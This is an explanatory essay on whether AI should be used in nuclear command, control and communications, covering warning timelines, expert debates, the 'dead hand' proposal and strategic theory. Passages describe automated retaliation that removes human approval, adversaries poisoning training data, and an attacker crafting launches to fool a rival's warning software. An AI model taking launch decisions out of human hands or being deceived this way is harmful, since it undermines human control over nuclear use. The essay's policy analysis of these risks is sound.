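# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications: the arguments for and against, and the case for debating them

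## What nuclear command and control does, and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people through which a national leader learns of a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and gets an order to the forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of this equipment dates from the Cold War, and the US military is now replacing it, at a cost that the Congressional Budget Office put at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034.

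The replacement of the nuclear command and control system has sharpened an argument about whether to use artificial intelligence in it. Some officers and analysts want AI in parts of the new system because it can sort data faster than people can. Others would keep it out altogether because a mistake could start a nuclear war. The two sides are often talking about different software and different parts of the system.

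### What the system has to do

The US Department of Defense named five functions of nuclear command and control in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of nuclear policy:

- Detection, warning and attack characterisation: sensors pick up a launch, and officers work out what is coming, from where and towards what.
- Adaptive nuclear planning: staff prepare options for the use of nuclear weapons and rework them as a crisis changes.
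- Decision-making conferencing: secure calls bring the President, advisers and commanders together.
- Receiving and executing presidential orders: crews receive an order, check that it is genuine and carry it out.
- Management and direction of forces: commanders keep track of their bombers, submarines and missiles, and move them.

All five must meet the "always/never" requirement. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain that the forces must always be able to carry out a launch the President orders, whatever the conditions, and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the President's authority. These requirements conflict because safeguards against unauthorised use also add ways for a genuine order to fail or arrive late. Most American warheads, for example, have electronic locks that will not open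 without a code, and two people must act together at critical steps. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that engineers deliberately designed the locks to slow things down. Software that removes delay may therefore make it easier to carry out a genuine order but weaken the protection against accidental or unauthorised use.

Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020), in *NC3*, describe a network with two layers. The "thick line" handles daily business and crises, and the "thin line" must still connect the President to the commanders when much of the rest of the network has been lost. The equipment built to survive includes aircraft that trail long wire antennas to transmit at very low radio frequencies, which can reach submerged submarines. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists repairing the thin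 line among the first priorities of modernisation, because the Cold War scenarios it was designed for remain possible. A program that depends on a distant data centre is of little use on the thin line, so its place, if it has one at all, is on the thick line.

The thick line also has non-nuclear uses. The military's hardened communications satellites are certified for nuclear use, but Hays notes that they have mostly carried conventional traffic. Warning radars also serve missile defence. Software that a service buys for conventional war can therefore end up in systems used for nuclear decisions without anyone choosing to put it there.

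### Half an hour, from launch to order

The prospect of a large attack on the United States with intercontinental missiles shaped the whole design of nuclear command and control. The missiles would take roughly 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the missiles' launch point and path, and at only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines, which burn for the first few minutes of flight. Computers on the ground compare the signal with the known signs of a missile launch and send a report to the warning centres. When the engines stop, the plume disappears and the missiles coast through space. The next evidence comes from ground-based radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which can track the missiles only after they have climbed above the radar's horizon.

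Under the rule known as dual phenomenology, an attack warning should rest on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might fool an infrared satellite, but it will not produce a radar echo on a missile's path. False alarms in 1979 and 1980 showed why a single source was not enough. Outsiders know less about how strictly the rule is applied. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the President. The two accounts are consistent if an early report can prompt people to start responding but only a confirmed one counts as an attack.

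Meanwhile, officers hold a telephone conference to assess the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference links the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. Each call follows a script. The President hears what the sensors have detected and which responses are available, most of them from plans that staff prepared long before. The President alone decides; as Hersman and colleagues note, neither the military advisers nor Congress has to agree.

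If the President orders a strike, he proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people at each post act together. Missiles in silos can launch quickly and nobody can call them back, whereas bombers can turn around.

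Public descriptions give the order of events more readily than their timing, so this example uses made-up figures to show roughly how long is left for a decision. Suppose an incoming missile takes 28 minutes to arrive, sensors and the officers who read them need eight minutes to detect and assess it, and sending the order and launching missiles from their silos takes five. That leaves 15 minutes to find the President, assemble the advisers, explain the situation and choose a response. If the radars confirm the attack late, or the President is asleep, only a few minutes may remain for the choice itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, speaks of "mere minutes" in such a case.

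Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. It imposes a deadline because silos are fixed targets, and a missile still in its silo when the warheads land may be lost. Hays lists two alternatives: responding after the first explosions, or riding out the whole attack and then retaliating with what survives, above all the submarines. The US government deliberately does not say which of the three it would choose, and its plans contain elements of all of them. The half-hour deadline is therefore set partly by physics and partly by policy, since a government prepared to wait for the first explosions has more time to think, whether or not its software improves.

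In a confrontation that starts with conventional fighting, leaders might have days or weeks rather than minutes, and their difficulty would then be too many reports.

Other nuclear-armed states organise command differently. Russia's system is the closest to the American one, a vast Cold War network under a single decision-maker. China, according to Saltini and colleagues, has a simpler system with less old hardware to adapt, and can adopt new technology faster. India gives authority to a political council and Pakistan to a command authority, each led by the country's prime minister. Both countries keep their command posts close to the political centre, so losing one site could matter a great deal. The British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if all communication fails and don't depend on warning software.

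### Three things called AI

The oldest kind of software called AI consists of rules that people write by hand. A programmer might tell the computer to raise an alert if the heat exceeds a certain level and the track curves like a ballistic missile's. An engineer can read the rule, question it and test what it does at the threshold. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count such programs as AI and write that missile early warning relies on them. American air-defence computers were already processing radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s software was picking missile plumes out of the background in satellite data.

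In machine learning, developers give the computer many examples instead of writing a rule by hand. The examples might be sensor recordings that people have labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and the computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers match the labels. This works well where a pattern is real but hard to put into words, as with objects in satellite photographs. The finished program may be as repeatable as a hand-written rule, giving the same output for the same input every time, but engineers cannot read it to find out in advance how it will treat an input unlike the examples.

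Language models are machine-learning systems trained on text. They can summarise reports, answer questions, draft plans and operate other software. A track classifier has a handful of possible outputs, but a language model can produce almost any text, and a small change in the wording of a question may change its answer, so it has to be tested differently. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. He worried less that someone would install one in a command post than that an analyst elsewhere would use one to write an assessment, which would then reach nuclear planners with no record of how it was produced.

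### Where the person stands

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's action. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves. With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless someone stops it. With the human *out of* the loop, it acts without approval, and no one is in a position to stop it. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the President's nuclear decisions.

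Phrases such as "in the loop" describe a human's role in one action at a time. A President may be fully in the loop for a launch while a program earlier in the process discards faint radar returns that no officer ever sees. The President then approves or refuses the launch based on information that software has already filtered.

Human approval can also be nominal because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should raise doubts. An officer with four minutes to report might see a screen that reads "attack, 97 per cent". Even if the rules invite disagreement, the officer would have to trust their own unease over that number. Hays argues that such nominal oversight often collapses under time pressure and overload, and wants designers to build for good decisions instead of fast ones.

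### A ladder of uses

"AI in NC3" can refer to any of the following, from the trivial to the extreme.

| Use | What the software does | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Word processing | Corrects or drafts a staff paper | Leave a bad sentence for an editor to fix |
| Predictive maintenance | Estimates when an antenna or generator will fail | Waste a spare part, or miss a breakdown |
| Signal processing | Separates radar or infrared signals from noise | Hide a faint track, or create a false one |
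| Missile-track classification | Labels a track as missile, satellite, debris or decoy | Raise a false warning, or miss an attack |
| Intelligence fusion | Combines sensor data, intercepts and reports into one picture | Mislead leaders about an adversary's intentions |
| Recommended options | Ranks possible responses for the President and advisers | Make a disastrous option look like the best one |
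| Automatic launch | Sends the order without human approval | Start a nuclear war that nobody chose |

The order is only approximate, because the danger of a use depends on its context. Hays sorts uses into three levels of risk and puts maintenance, equipment monitoring and training simulators at the lowest. He puts rerouting messages around a damaged network in the middle, since an automatic reroute might cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation. His highest level includes automatic launch, threat assessment by opaque models that drives a launch-on-warning decision, and crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it. A track classifier would be much less dangerous in a country that had resolved to wait for the first explosions than in one prepared to launch on warning.

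A single yes or no to AI in NC3 therefore settles very little, and the phrase easily misleads. In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. That same month, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Both statements can be true if Mishra and Reiner are counting hand-written rules as AI and Shanahan means something newer.

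Rejecting AI in every row of the table is still a coherent position, provided its holders say what counts as AI. Few people want to switch off warning software that has run since the 1970s. But a critic could propose keeping machine learning and language models out of every row, including maintenance, arguing that the rows are connected and that a tool people come to trust in one will spread to the next. Anyone who would allow these technologies in the upper rows has to explain what would stop that spread.

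## How experts have argued the question, and why many refuse to call it crazy

Much of the public argument began with the most extreme use, automatic launch. In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in nuclear education for the US Air Force, wrote that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine for defence specialists, published their article, *America Needs a Dead Hand*, and the Air Force's college for officers, Air University, republished it. A dead hand is a system that brings about nuclear retaliation, wholly or partly automatically, after an attack has killed the leadership.

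Lowther and McGiffin worried that a President would have too little time to choose a response. Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at five times the speed of sound or more, and stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low to avoid radar, could leave six minutes at most. They suggested that the President decide in advance which response suited which attack. Software would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and send the order. This went further than the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was built for a case in which the leaders might be dead. The American software would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, possibly while the President was alive and before any warhead had landed.

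AI was the last of four options in the article. The others were missiles moved by road and rail so they could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on evidence that an enemy was about to attack, and new weapons close to Russian or Chinese territory, which would shorten those governments' warning time too and might push them into arms control. The two men also acknowledged AI's limits. They called its failures "numerous", thought it might ease the time problem only "to a small degree", and pointed out that software can't learn from repeated nuclear wars as it can from repeated games of Go.

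Lowther and McGiffin had predicted that their proposal would be compared to science fiction, and it was. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and many readers' comments were jokes about the *Terminator* films. Field also interviewed Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who raised three objections. Officers might trust the machine too much, programmers would have only simulated attacks to train it on, and a government confident that it can retaliate after a strike has little need to launch faster. Lowther and McGiffin's answer to the last point was that a country retaliating in this way has already been attacked.

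Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2019, had also read the article. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he told a conference at Georgetown University, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He described himself as the department's strongest proponent of AI, but said nuclear command was the one area where he paused.

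The most thorough rebuttal came from Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst, whose *Whither Skynet?* (2019) disputed the premise. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a President more warning, though its target is harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast had been a problem for decades. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope when an enemy was feeding it false data and destroying its sensors.

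Yet O'Brien opened with an argument *for* AI elsewhere in the system. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage port on the Kola Peninsula, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. Meanwhile, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade an island that very probably had nuclear warheads on it. O'Brien thought software that connected such reports in time would be "absolutely invaluable", as long as it only aided the people deciding.

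Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had misrepresented the article and condemned it as heresy. The complaint is partly fair, since some of the mockery ignored the article's hedges and its other three options. But Lowther admitted that the title was meant to provoke, and Horowitz and O'Brien had answered what the article actually proposed. Lowther argued more persuasively that sceptics expect perfection from a machine but not from people, who have avoided nuclear disaster through layers of protection rather than by being flawless. He wanted the same layers around any AI.

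### A count of 99 systems

In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019), Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener called for a debate about the technical merits and dangers of particular uses. Reiner had worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, and Wehsener was an analyst at the same small Californian think tank, Technology for Global Security. They wrote that sorting opinions into "that's crazy" and "just don't" did not help, and neither did a vague call for an automated response system. They didn't endorse the dead hand, but they objected to people laughing at it because AI of some kind had been in nuclear command since the Cold War, more was probably coming, and somebody had to work out where it would be used and at what risk.

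Reiner and Wehsener tried to count the systems in American nuclear command and control that might use deep learning, the kind of machine learning that passes data through many layers of artificial neurons. Outside estimates of the total number of systems ranged from 107 to 240. From public sources, they could identify about 99. After interviewing specialists in machine learning and in nuclear command, they concluded that about 39 per cent of the 99, or roughly 39 systems, were plausible candidates. Applying the same percentage to the highest estimate, 240, gave them their headline figure of "93-plus".

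The step from 39 to 93 is weak because it assumes that the 141 systems Reiner and Wehsener could not see resemble the 99 they could. Systems that appear in public documents may well be the more ordinary ones. The total would be 39 if none of the hidden systems were candidates and 180 if all of them were. Applying the same percentage to the low estimate of 107 systems gives about 42. Reiner and Wehsener acknowledged much of this. They added that their count left out most space systems, some of which they thought were prime candidates, and that no designer they had spoken to had expressed any intention of using deep learning in the systems on their list.

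The figure also counts candidates without weighting them for danger, so a bomber's radio and a program for sorting missile tracks would each count as one. The examples they gave were mostly communications equipment, such as a receiver terminal, the submarine radio room and a satellite service. Deep learning might clean up a noisy signal there. A fault could still garble or delay an order, and they asked how errors would compound when many such systems pass information upwards, but none of these uses would hand a launch decision to a machine. The exercise is useful because it shows that machines deciding whether to launch, which the phrase "AI in nuclear command" may bring to mind, hardly figure among the candidates.

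When C4ISRNET, a defence news site, published the count again in April 2020, the article included a warning that command systems using machine learning would probably be less credible at first, because neither their owners nor their rivals could be sure how they would behave.

### Mineiro against Scharre

On 24 January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should increase its reliance on AI "to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems". Sarah Mineiro, a defence consultant and former Pentagon official, spoke in favour. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who wrote a well-known book on autonomous weapons, spoke against. CSIS's transcript, *PONI Live Debate* (2025), shows that both speakers conceded a good deal in about an hour.

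Mineiro began with the broadest position she could, warning the audience that she was probably exaggerating it for the occasion. She said AI was appropriate across almost the whole system, except for the automated release of nuclear weapons. She gave three arguments. AI was already used to design computer chips, to process images and signals, and in the certified systems that assess missile warnings. It could give the President more time to decide by working out faster what was coming and along which path. And it could improve war games, exercises and force planning, for which the government already bought supercomputers.

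Scharre replied that Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, had become shorthand "for how crazy of an idea it is" to put AI into nuclear command. He argued that AI does badly in situations unlike its training data, and that a nuclear crisis would be such a situation. A system might therefore run well for years, earn its operators' trust, and then fail in a crisis. Keeping a human in the loop would not prevent this if the human no longer understood the machine. Adversaries could also tamper with the training data in ways that no test would reveal. Scharre added that the nuclear forces make mistakes like anyone else, recalling that in 2007 the Air Force lost track for 36 hours of six nuclear missiles that a crew had flown from North Dakota to Louisiana.

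The discussant, Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, suggested that in that last example an automatic alert asking whether anyone had counted the weapons would have helped. Scharre agreed that it could have. By then he had also accepted AI in chip design and autopilots, and in his closing remarks he added computer vision for finding an adversary's mobile missile launchers. He called giving leaders more time an admirable goal, but doubted that a prediction would give a President more time if the President didn't know whether to trust it. He thought explainable AI, which would let engineers see why it gave an answer, would be a "gamechanger" but was a long way off.

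Mineiro also shifted her position. She conceded that biased training data was a danger and had no easy answer to automation bias. Her opening position would have allowed software to help generate the response to an attack, but she ruled this out in her rebuttal. When the moderator asked whether, after a failure, investigators could always trace who was responsible for information that AI had helped to produce, she answered, "No. You would not." She spoke repeatedly of a human *on* the loop for nuclear use, though everything else she said suggests that she meant *in* the loop.

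They still disagreed about using AI in the steps between the sensor and the President. Mineiro wanted machine learning to classify incoming missiles and determine their flight paths. Scharre objected to AI in decisions about nuclear use and also in "information that feeds into the decision-making" if a crisis might change it, and he thought a program for predicting surprise attacks would be terrible. He considered a task suitable for AI if it had plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Only part of missile warning meets that test. Satellites regularly record rocket launches, so a program that tells an engine plume from a sunlit cloud has real examples to learn from, at least while nobody is trying to fool it. No such record exists for judging whether five tracks on a screen are the start of a war. Neither speaker divided the task this way, and they may have disagreed less about detecting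 launches than the motion made it seem.

### The case for keeping AI out altogether

Papers reject AI in nuclear command outright more often in their titles than in their texts. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, an essay from around the end of 2019, condemns "integrating" AI with nuclear command in its title, but allows that AI might guard nuclear materials, detect cyber intrusions or even support some decisions, and attacks only the dead hand. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting near Rome in July 2026 called for a treaty against "reckless integration", wording that leaves room for other kinds of integration. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants a tool that supports human decisions without too much autonomy.

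Some positions come closer to calling it crazy. Inter Press Service's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) says the United Nations has warned that integrating AI into nuclear command is an unacceptable risk to global security, with no exception for harmless uses. Alice Saltini, a nuclear policy researcher, wrote for the European Leadership Network of an "urgent need for a moratorium" on putting neural networks into the critical parts of nuclear command until engineers can fully explain how the networks reach their answers. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), she asked the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by treaty to agree on a moratorium for high-risk models, and proposed a scoring system to identify them. Parke (2023), who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, thinks that regulating the new risks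 "will never be enough" and that governments must get rid of the weapons themselves.

Nobody on this side has set out the whole argument in one place. It has at least four parts, and they are stronger than jokes about Skynet suggest.

People keep a simple taboo more easily than a graded rule. An officer or a contractor knows when he is breaking a total ban, but a rule that allows AI "only where the risk is acceptable" requires somebody to judge the risk, and that person's budget or career will often depend on the answer. Even the one principle that most governments accept, human control over nuclear decisions, has proved hard to define. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed it without any agreed understanding of what it means in practice.

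*Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay from *The Atlantic* reprinted by Reader Supported News, raises the further concern that one modest integration after another could carry AI up the chain of command. Reiner and Wehsener partly concede this. They wrote that if contractors can integrate a technology they probably will, since that is how the defence industry "keeps its bread buttered".

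ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation published in 2026, shows how the slide might happen. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, wanted one firm line, at the President's initial decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he supposed, AI would be making "a ton of decisions", possibly about further nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, who had been the National Security Council's senior director for arms control, imagined a President thirty years from now approving a single option, after which autonomous systems already in the region would strike their targets without separate approval. McGuire later said that for the foreseeable future he would probably be comfortable with a second line, against fully autonomous nuclear weapons. People who worry about creep fear this kind of progression, in which each step is reasonable given the one before.

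Debating an idea may lend it respectability, and the dead hand is an example. In March 2024 Lowther and McGiffin renewed their proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In the new version's manual mode, software would process warnings faster and remind the President of the response he had chosen in advance. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to that response and authorise the strike. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before passing anything on; otherwise a human would step in. Lowther and McGiffin said this avoided giving AI the authority to decide, which is hard to accept, since in automatic mode the software would decide that an attack was under way. In support, they quoted a passage that Reiner and Wehsener had written to turn discussion away from the dead hand. They included the whole sentence pleading against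 dismissing such ideas as "that's crazy", even though it also criticised their own first article.

The final argument is about the stakes. Engineers learn from accidents with most technologies, and Scharre doubted that self-driving cars could have become safe without any, but there may be no second attempt with a nuclear command system. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid a step that could end in catastrophe even before anyone has proved that it will. He said that the goal was "not to halt AI adoption", but he thought that careful study might justify outright prohibitions in some places.

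### Which replies work

Mineiro, and Reiner and Wehsener, replied that AI is already present in NC3. McGuire put it most bluntly, saying that "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong". This is a poor argument for adding more AI. Saltini agrees that older rule-based software is already there, but thinks comparing it with deep learning is unhelpful because the two differ so much. The reply does weaken the taboo, however, because a taboo depends on the belief that nobody does the thing. Existing systems would also violate a flat "no AI" rule as soon as it took effect.

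One objection to a ban is that AI is hard to define. Mineiro joked that the hundred people in the room held at least two hundred definitions of it. Her own came from American law and takes in any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, which would cover a good deal of warning software from the 1970s. The confusion is such that, in the same month she called the use of AI in nuclear command a "blanket fact", Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) described nuclear command as the one area still off-limits to the military's AI experiments. The objection therefore works against the slogan "no AI in nuclear command", but not against Saltini's moratorium, which names a technique, covers only critical systems and gives a condition for lifting it. A purchasing office could apply that moratorium once someone had written down which systems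 are critical.

The boundaries of nuclear command are harder to define than AI is. Nobody can list every conventional sensor and intelligence office whose reports may reach the President, and Shanahan regards it as all but certain that such neighbouring systems will use AI. A ban on AI within nuclear command would therefore not stop AI from influencing it. A more permissive, graded rule has the same weakness, so this is a reason not to rely on either rule alone, but it is no reason to prefer the graded one.

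The third reply is that outsiders who dismiss the subject leave the choices to insiders. Reiner and Wehsener made this argument in 2019, when they took the dead hand article as a sign of an intense debate inside the government. Reiner repeated the guess more cautiously in the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), admitting that he did not know how seriously officials were considering such ideas. McGuire's recollections are better evidence, and they suggest that people don't bother to forbid an idea they consider too absurd to discuss. When he proposed in 2021 that the United States declare it would not use AI for nuclear decisions, people from the Defense Department responded, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He thinks the commitment got into the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* almost because they had more important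 things to deal with.

This reply answers the refusal to debate, but it doesn't show that AI should be allowed into nuclear command, control and communications. A person can join the technical debate, read everything and still conclude that neural networks should stay out. O'Brien argued this way about the dead hand. Ridicule may even have been useful, since by 2025 Mineiro, who argued for almost every other use of AI, would not defend automated release. It is impossible to tell how much of that consensus came from mockery and how much from objections like O'Brien's. A narrower version of the legitimation worry remains, which is that people need to be exact about which use they are discussing so that approval of a better radio receiver isn't taken as approval of a faster launch.

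The three replies barely address precaution, which is part of the case for rejection. The answer to it has to be that the existing system is dangerous too. Andrews's question about the missing missiles pointed to this, and the *Aleksandrovsk* episode suggests it is true of human analysts. If AI would prevent more disasters than it caused, caution would favour using it. But the comparison has to include cheaper remedies. O'Brien proposed mobile command posts, and restoring the next presidential aircraft's ability to refuel in the air, which would add hours where faster software might add minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop found no agreed American guidance or metrics for comparing AI with changes in equipment or doctrine that might work as well or better. Until that comparison can be made for a particular use, a moratorium on neural networks in warning and decision support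 is a reasonable position, and the burden of proof is on those who want to lift it.

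## What strategic theory predicts

To compare AI with the alternatives, analysts need some idea of how governments would behave once they had it, and there has never been a nuclear exchange to learn from. They therefore often reason from incentives, asking what a leader would do if a new tool changed what that leader knew or feared, and how a rival would respond. This method can identify a danger and the conditions it depends on, but not how large the danger is. It also often supports opposite predictions, because a leader may have reasons both to wait and to launch.

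*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held in 2017 for specialists in AI and nuclear security. Participants broadly agreed that by 2040 AI could badly weaken strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. They disagreed about how and why. Some thought nuclear war too complicated for AI to make much difference. Others wanted to keep algorithms out of every nuclear decision. A third group expected adversaries to fool the software, which could make matters better or worse depending on what the software was for. The disagreement about incentives has dated less than the study's technical forecast. Geist and Lohn thought an AI adviser on escalation would be feasible by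 2040, but anyone can now improvise one with a language model.

### More minutes, or fewer

Mineiro's argument that faster warning would give leaders more time to decide is a common one, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists the extra time among AI's stabilising effects. The sum is simple:

time to decide = launch deadline − time to assess the warning − time to send the order and launch

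The earlier made-up example left 15 minutes for the decision. Suppose software now cuts the assessment from eight minutes to four. In the table, the deadline runs from the enemy's launch, and the other figures are also invented.

| What happens | Launch deadline (minutes) | Assessment | Order and launch | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new software | 28 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Software halves the assessment, and nothing else changes | 28 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
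| Officers distrust the result and spend six minutes checking it | 28 | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Planners bring the deadline forward, to leave a safety margin | 21 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| The adversary deploys missiles that arrive sooner | 18 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The same program leaves the leader with anywhere from nine to 19 minutes. Whether it helps depends on how people use the four minutes it saves.

AI may not save four minutes, because part of any assessment is waiting for missiles to rise above the ground radars' horizon, and software cannot shorten that wait. A faster program might instead tempt officers to stop waiting and treat a confident reading of the satellite data as confirmation. If a program merged satellite and radar data into one verdict, a single fault could corrupt two checks that are supposed to be independent. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre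 works, identifies three factors that determine how dangerous a use of AI is: whether AI becomes a single point of failure in this way, what role people keep, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

The saved minutes also might not go to the leader. Shanahan reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that the Pentagon says it wants "decision advantage" from AI. Both phrases suggest that the armed forces value speed for its own sake, though neither rules out longer deliberation. A government could make a rule reserving any saved time for the President. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried less about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure, which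 is a reason to adopt such a rule.

Such a rule would not bind the adversary. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, will cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. O'Brien argued the opposite about Russia's Avangard, but the two claims may concern different sensors. Infrared satellites should still detect the rocket that launches a glider, but radars detect the glider late because it flies lower than a ballistic warhead. A leader would then get the first warning on time but the confirmation late, and faster processing would not make the radars detect the glider any sooner.

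AI Frontiers supports the case for more time with the Cuban missile crisis, when officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and later dropped them. The crisis is good evidence that extra days help, but weaker evidence that four extra minutes would. Four minutes might be enough to ask for a second radar reading, but hardly enough to talk a President out of a bad idea. Shanahan judges that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The arithmetic does not prove him right, but it shows that the optimistic answer holds only if everyone else's behaviour stays the same.

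### It depends on the forces

The calculation above assumes a leader who intends to launch before the warheads land. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, thinks discussions of AI too often leave out such assumptions. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's posture, by which he means its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities.

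Suppose two countries install the same warning software. The first relies on launch on warning to save the missiles in its silos. The second keeps most of its weapons on submarines and plans to answer an attack hours or days later. The software then wrongly reports a hundred incoming missiles. In the first country, the leader has about a quarter of an hour to decide whether to fire, and firing would start a nuclear war. In the second, the leader can alert the forces, move to a shelter and wait. When nothing has exploded half an hour later, the leader knows the report was false.

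If the software misses a real attack, the country that relies on launch on warning loses missiles it had counted on using. The other country loses people and cities, as it would have done anyway, but its plan for retaliation never depended on the warning. Launch on warning therefore makes both kinds of error more harmful, and software that reduces them more valuable. This is why Lin can write both that AI might resolve conflicting signals faster and that it might produce more false ones.

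Governments could also reduce the danger without any software. Lin's example is to get rid of silo-based missiles, since a missile doesn't need to be launched on warning if the enemy doesn't know where it is. He does not say whether the United States should do this. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The objection to waiting is that a leader must be confident that enough weapons, commanders and radio links would survive an attack, and a government without that confidence may see launch on warning as its only safe choice.

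States can also change their nuclear posture after the software is in place. Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, Chernavskikh and Palayer put Russia and the United States among the states that can launch within minutes. They expected China and India to need longer, because both promise not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads away from their launchers. A year later that division looked less secure. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. India has mounted 12 warheads on missiles in peacetime, according to *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* in The Wire, an Indian news outlet. Twelve warheads are not many, but a warning program that was fairly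 harmless when they were in storage becomes more dangerous once they are mounted on missiles.

AI might even encourage such changes. A government can launch on warning only if it trusts its warning systems, and Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, expected AI to improve China's ability to launch on warning. They thought China's promise not to strike first made it more likely to use AI in early warning. A country that has made this promise has a strong interest in detecting an enemy's attack.

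### What an adversary believes

A government may react to software that it wrongly believes a rival has. Shanahan warns that the perception that a state is automating its nuclear command, or thinking about it, could itself be destabilising. The steps from such a belief to war need careful analysis because the belief can have different effects.

If leaders in one country become convinced that their rival's retaliation is automatic, they might become more cautious, since nobody can talk a machine out of responding. Geist and Lohn accept that the threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best way to deter an attack out of the blue, but they call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and signalling to each other. The same leaders might then fear that a fault will launch the rival's missiles, and put their own forces on higher alert. They might also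 decide to strike first, though the argument for this is weaker, because an attack would set off the automatic response. They would have to believe that they could disable or deceive the system. Geist and Lohn describe an attacker who becomes convinced that a certain pattern of launches and trajectories will look safe to the other side's program.

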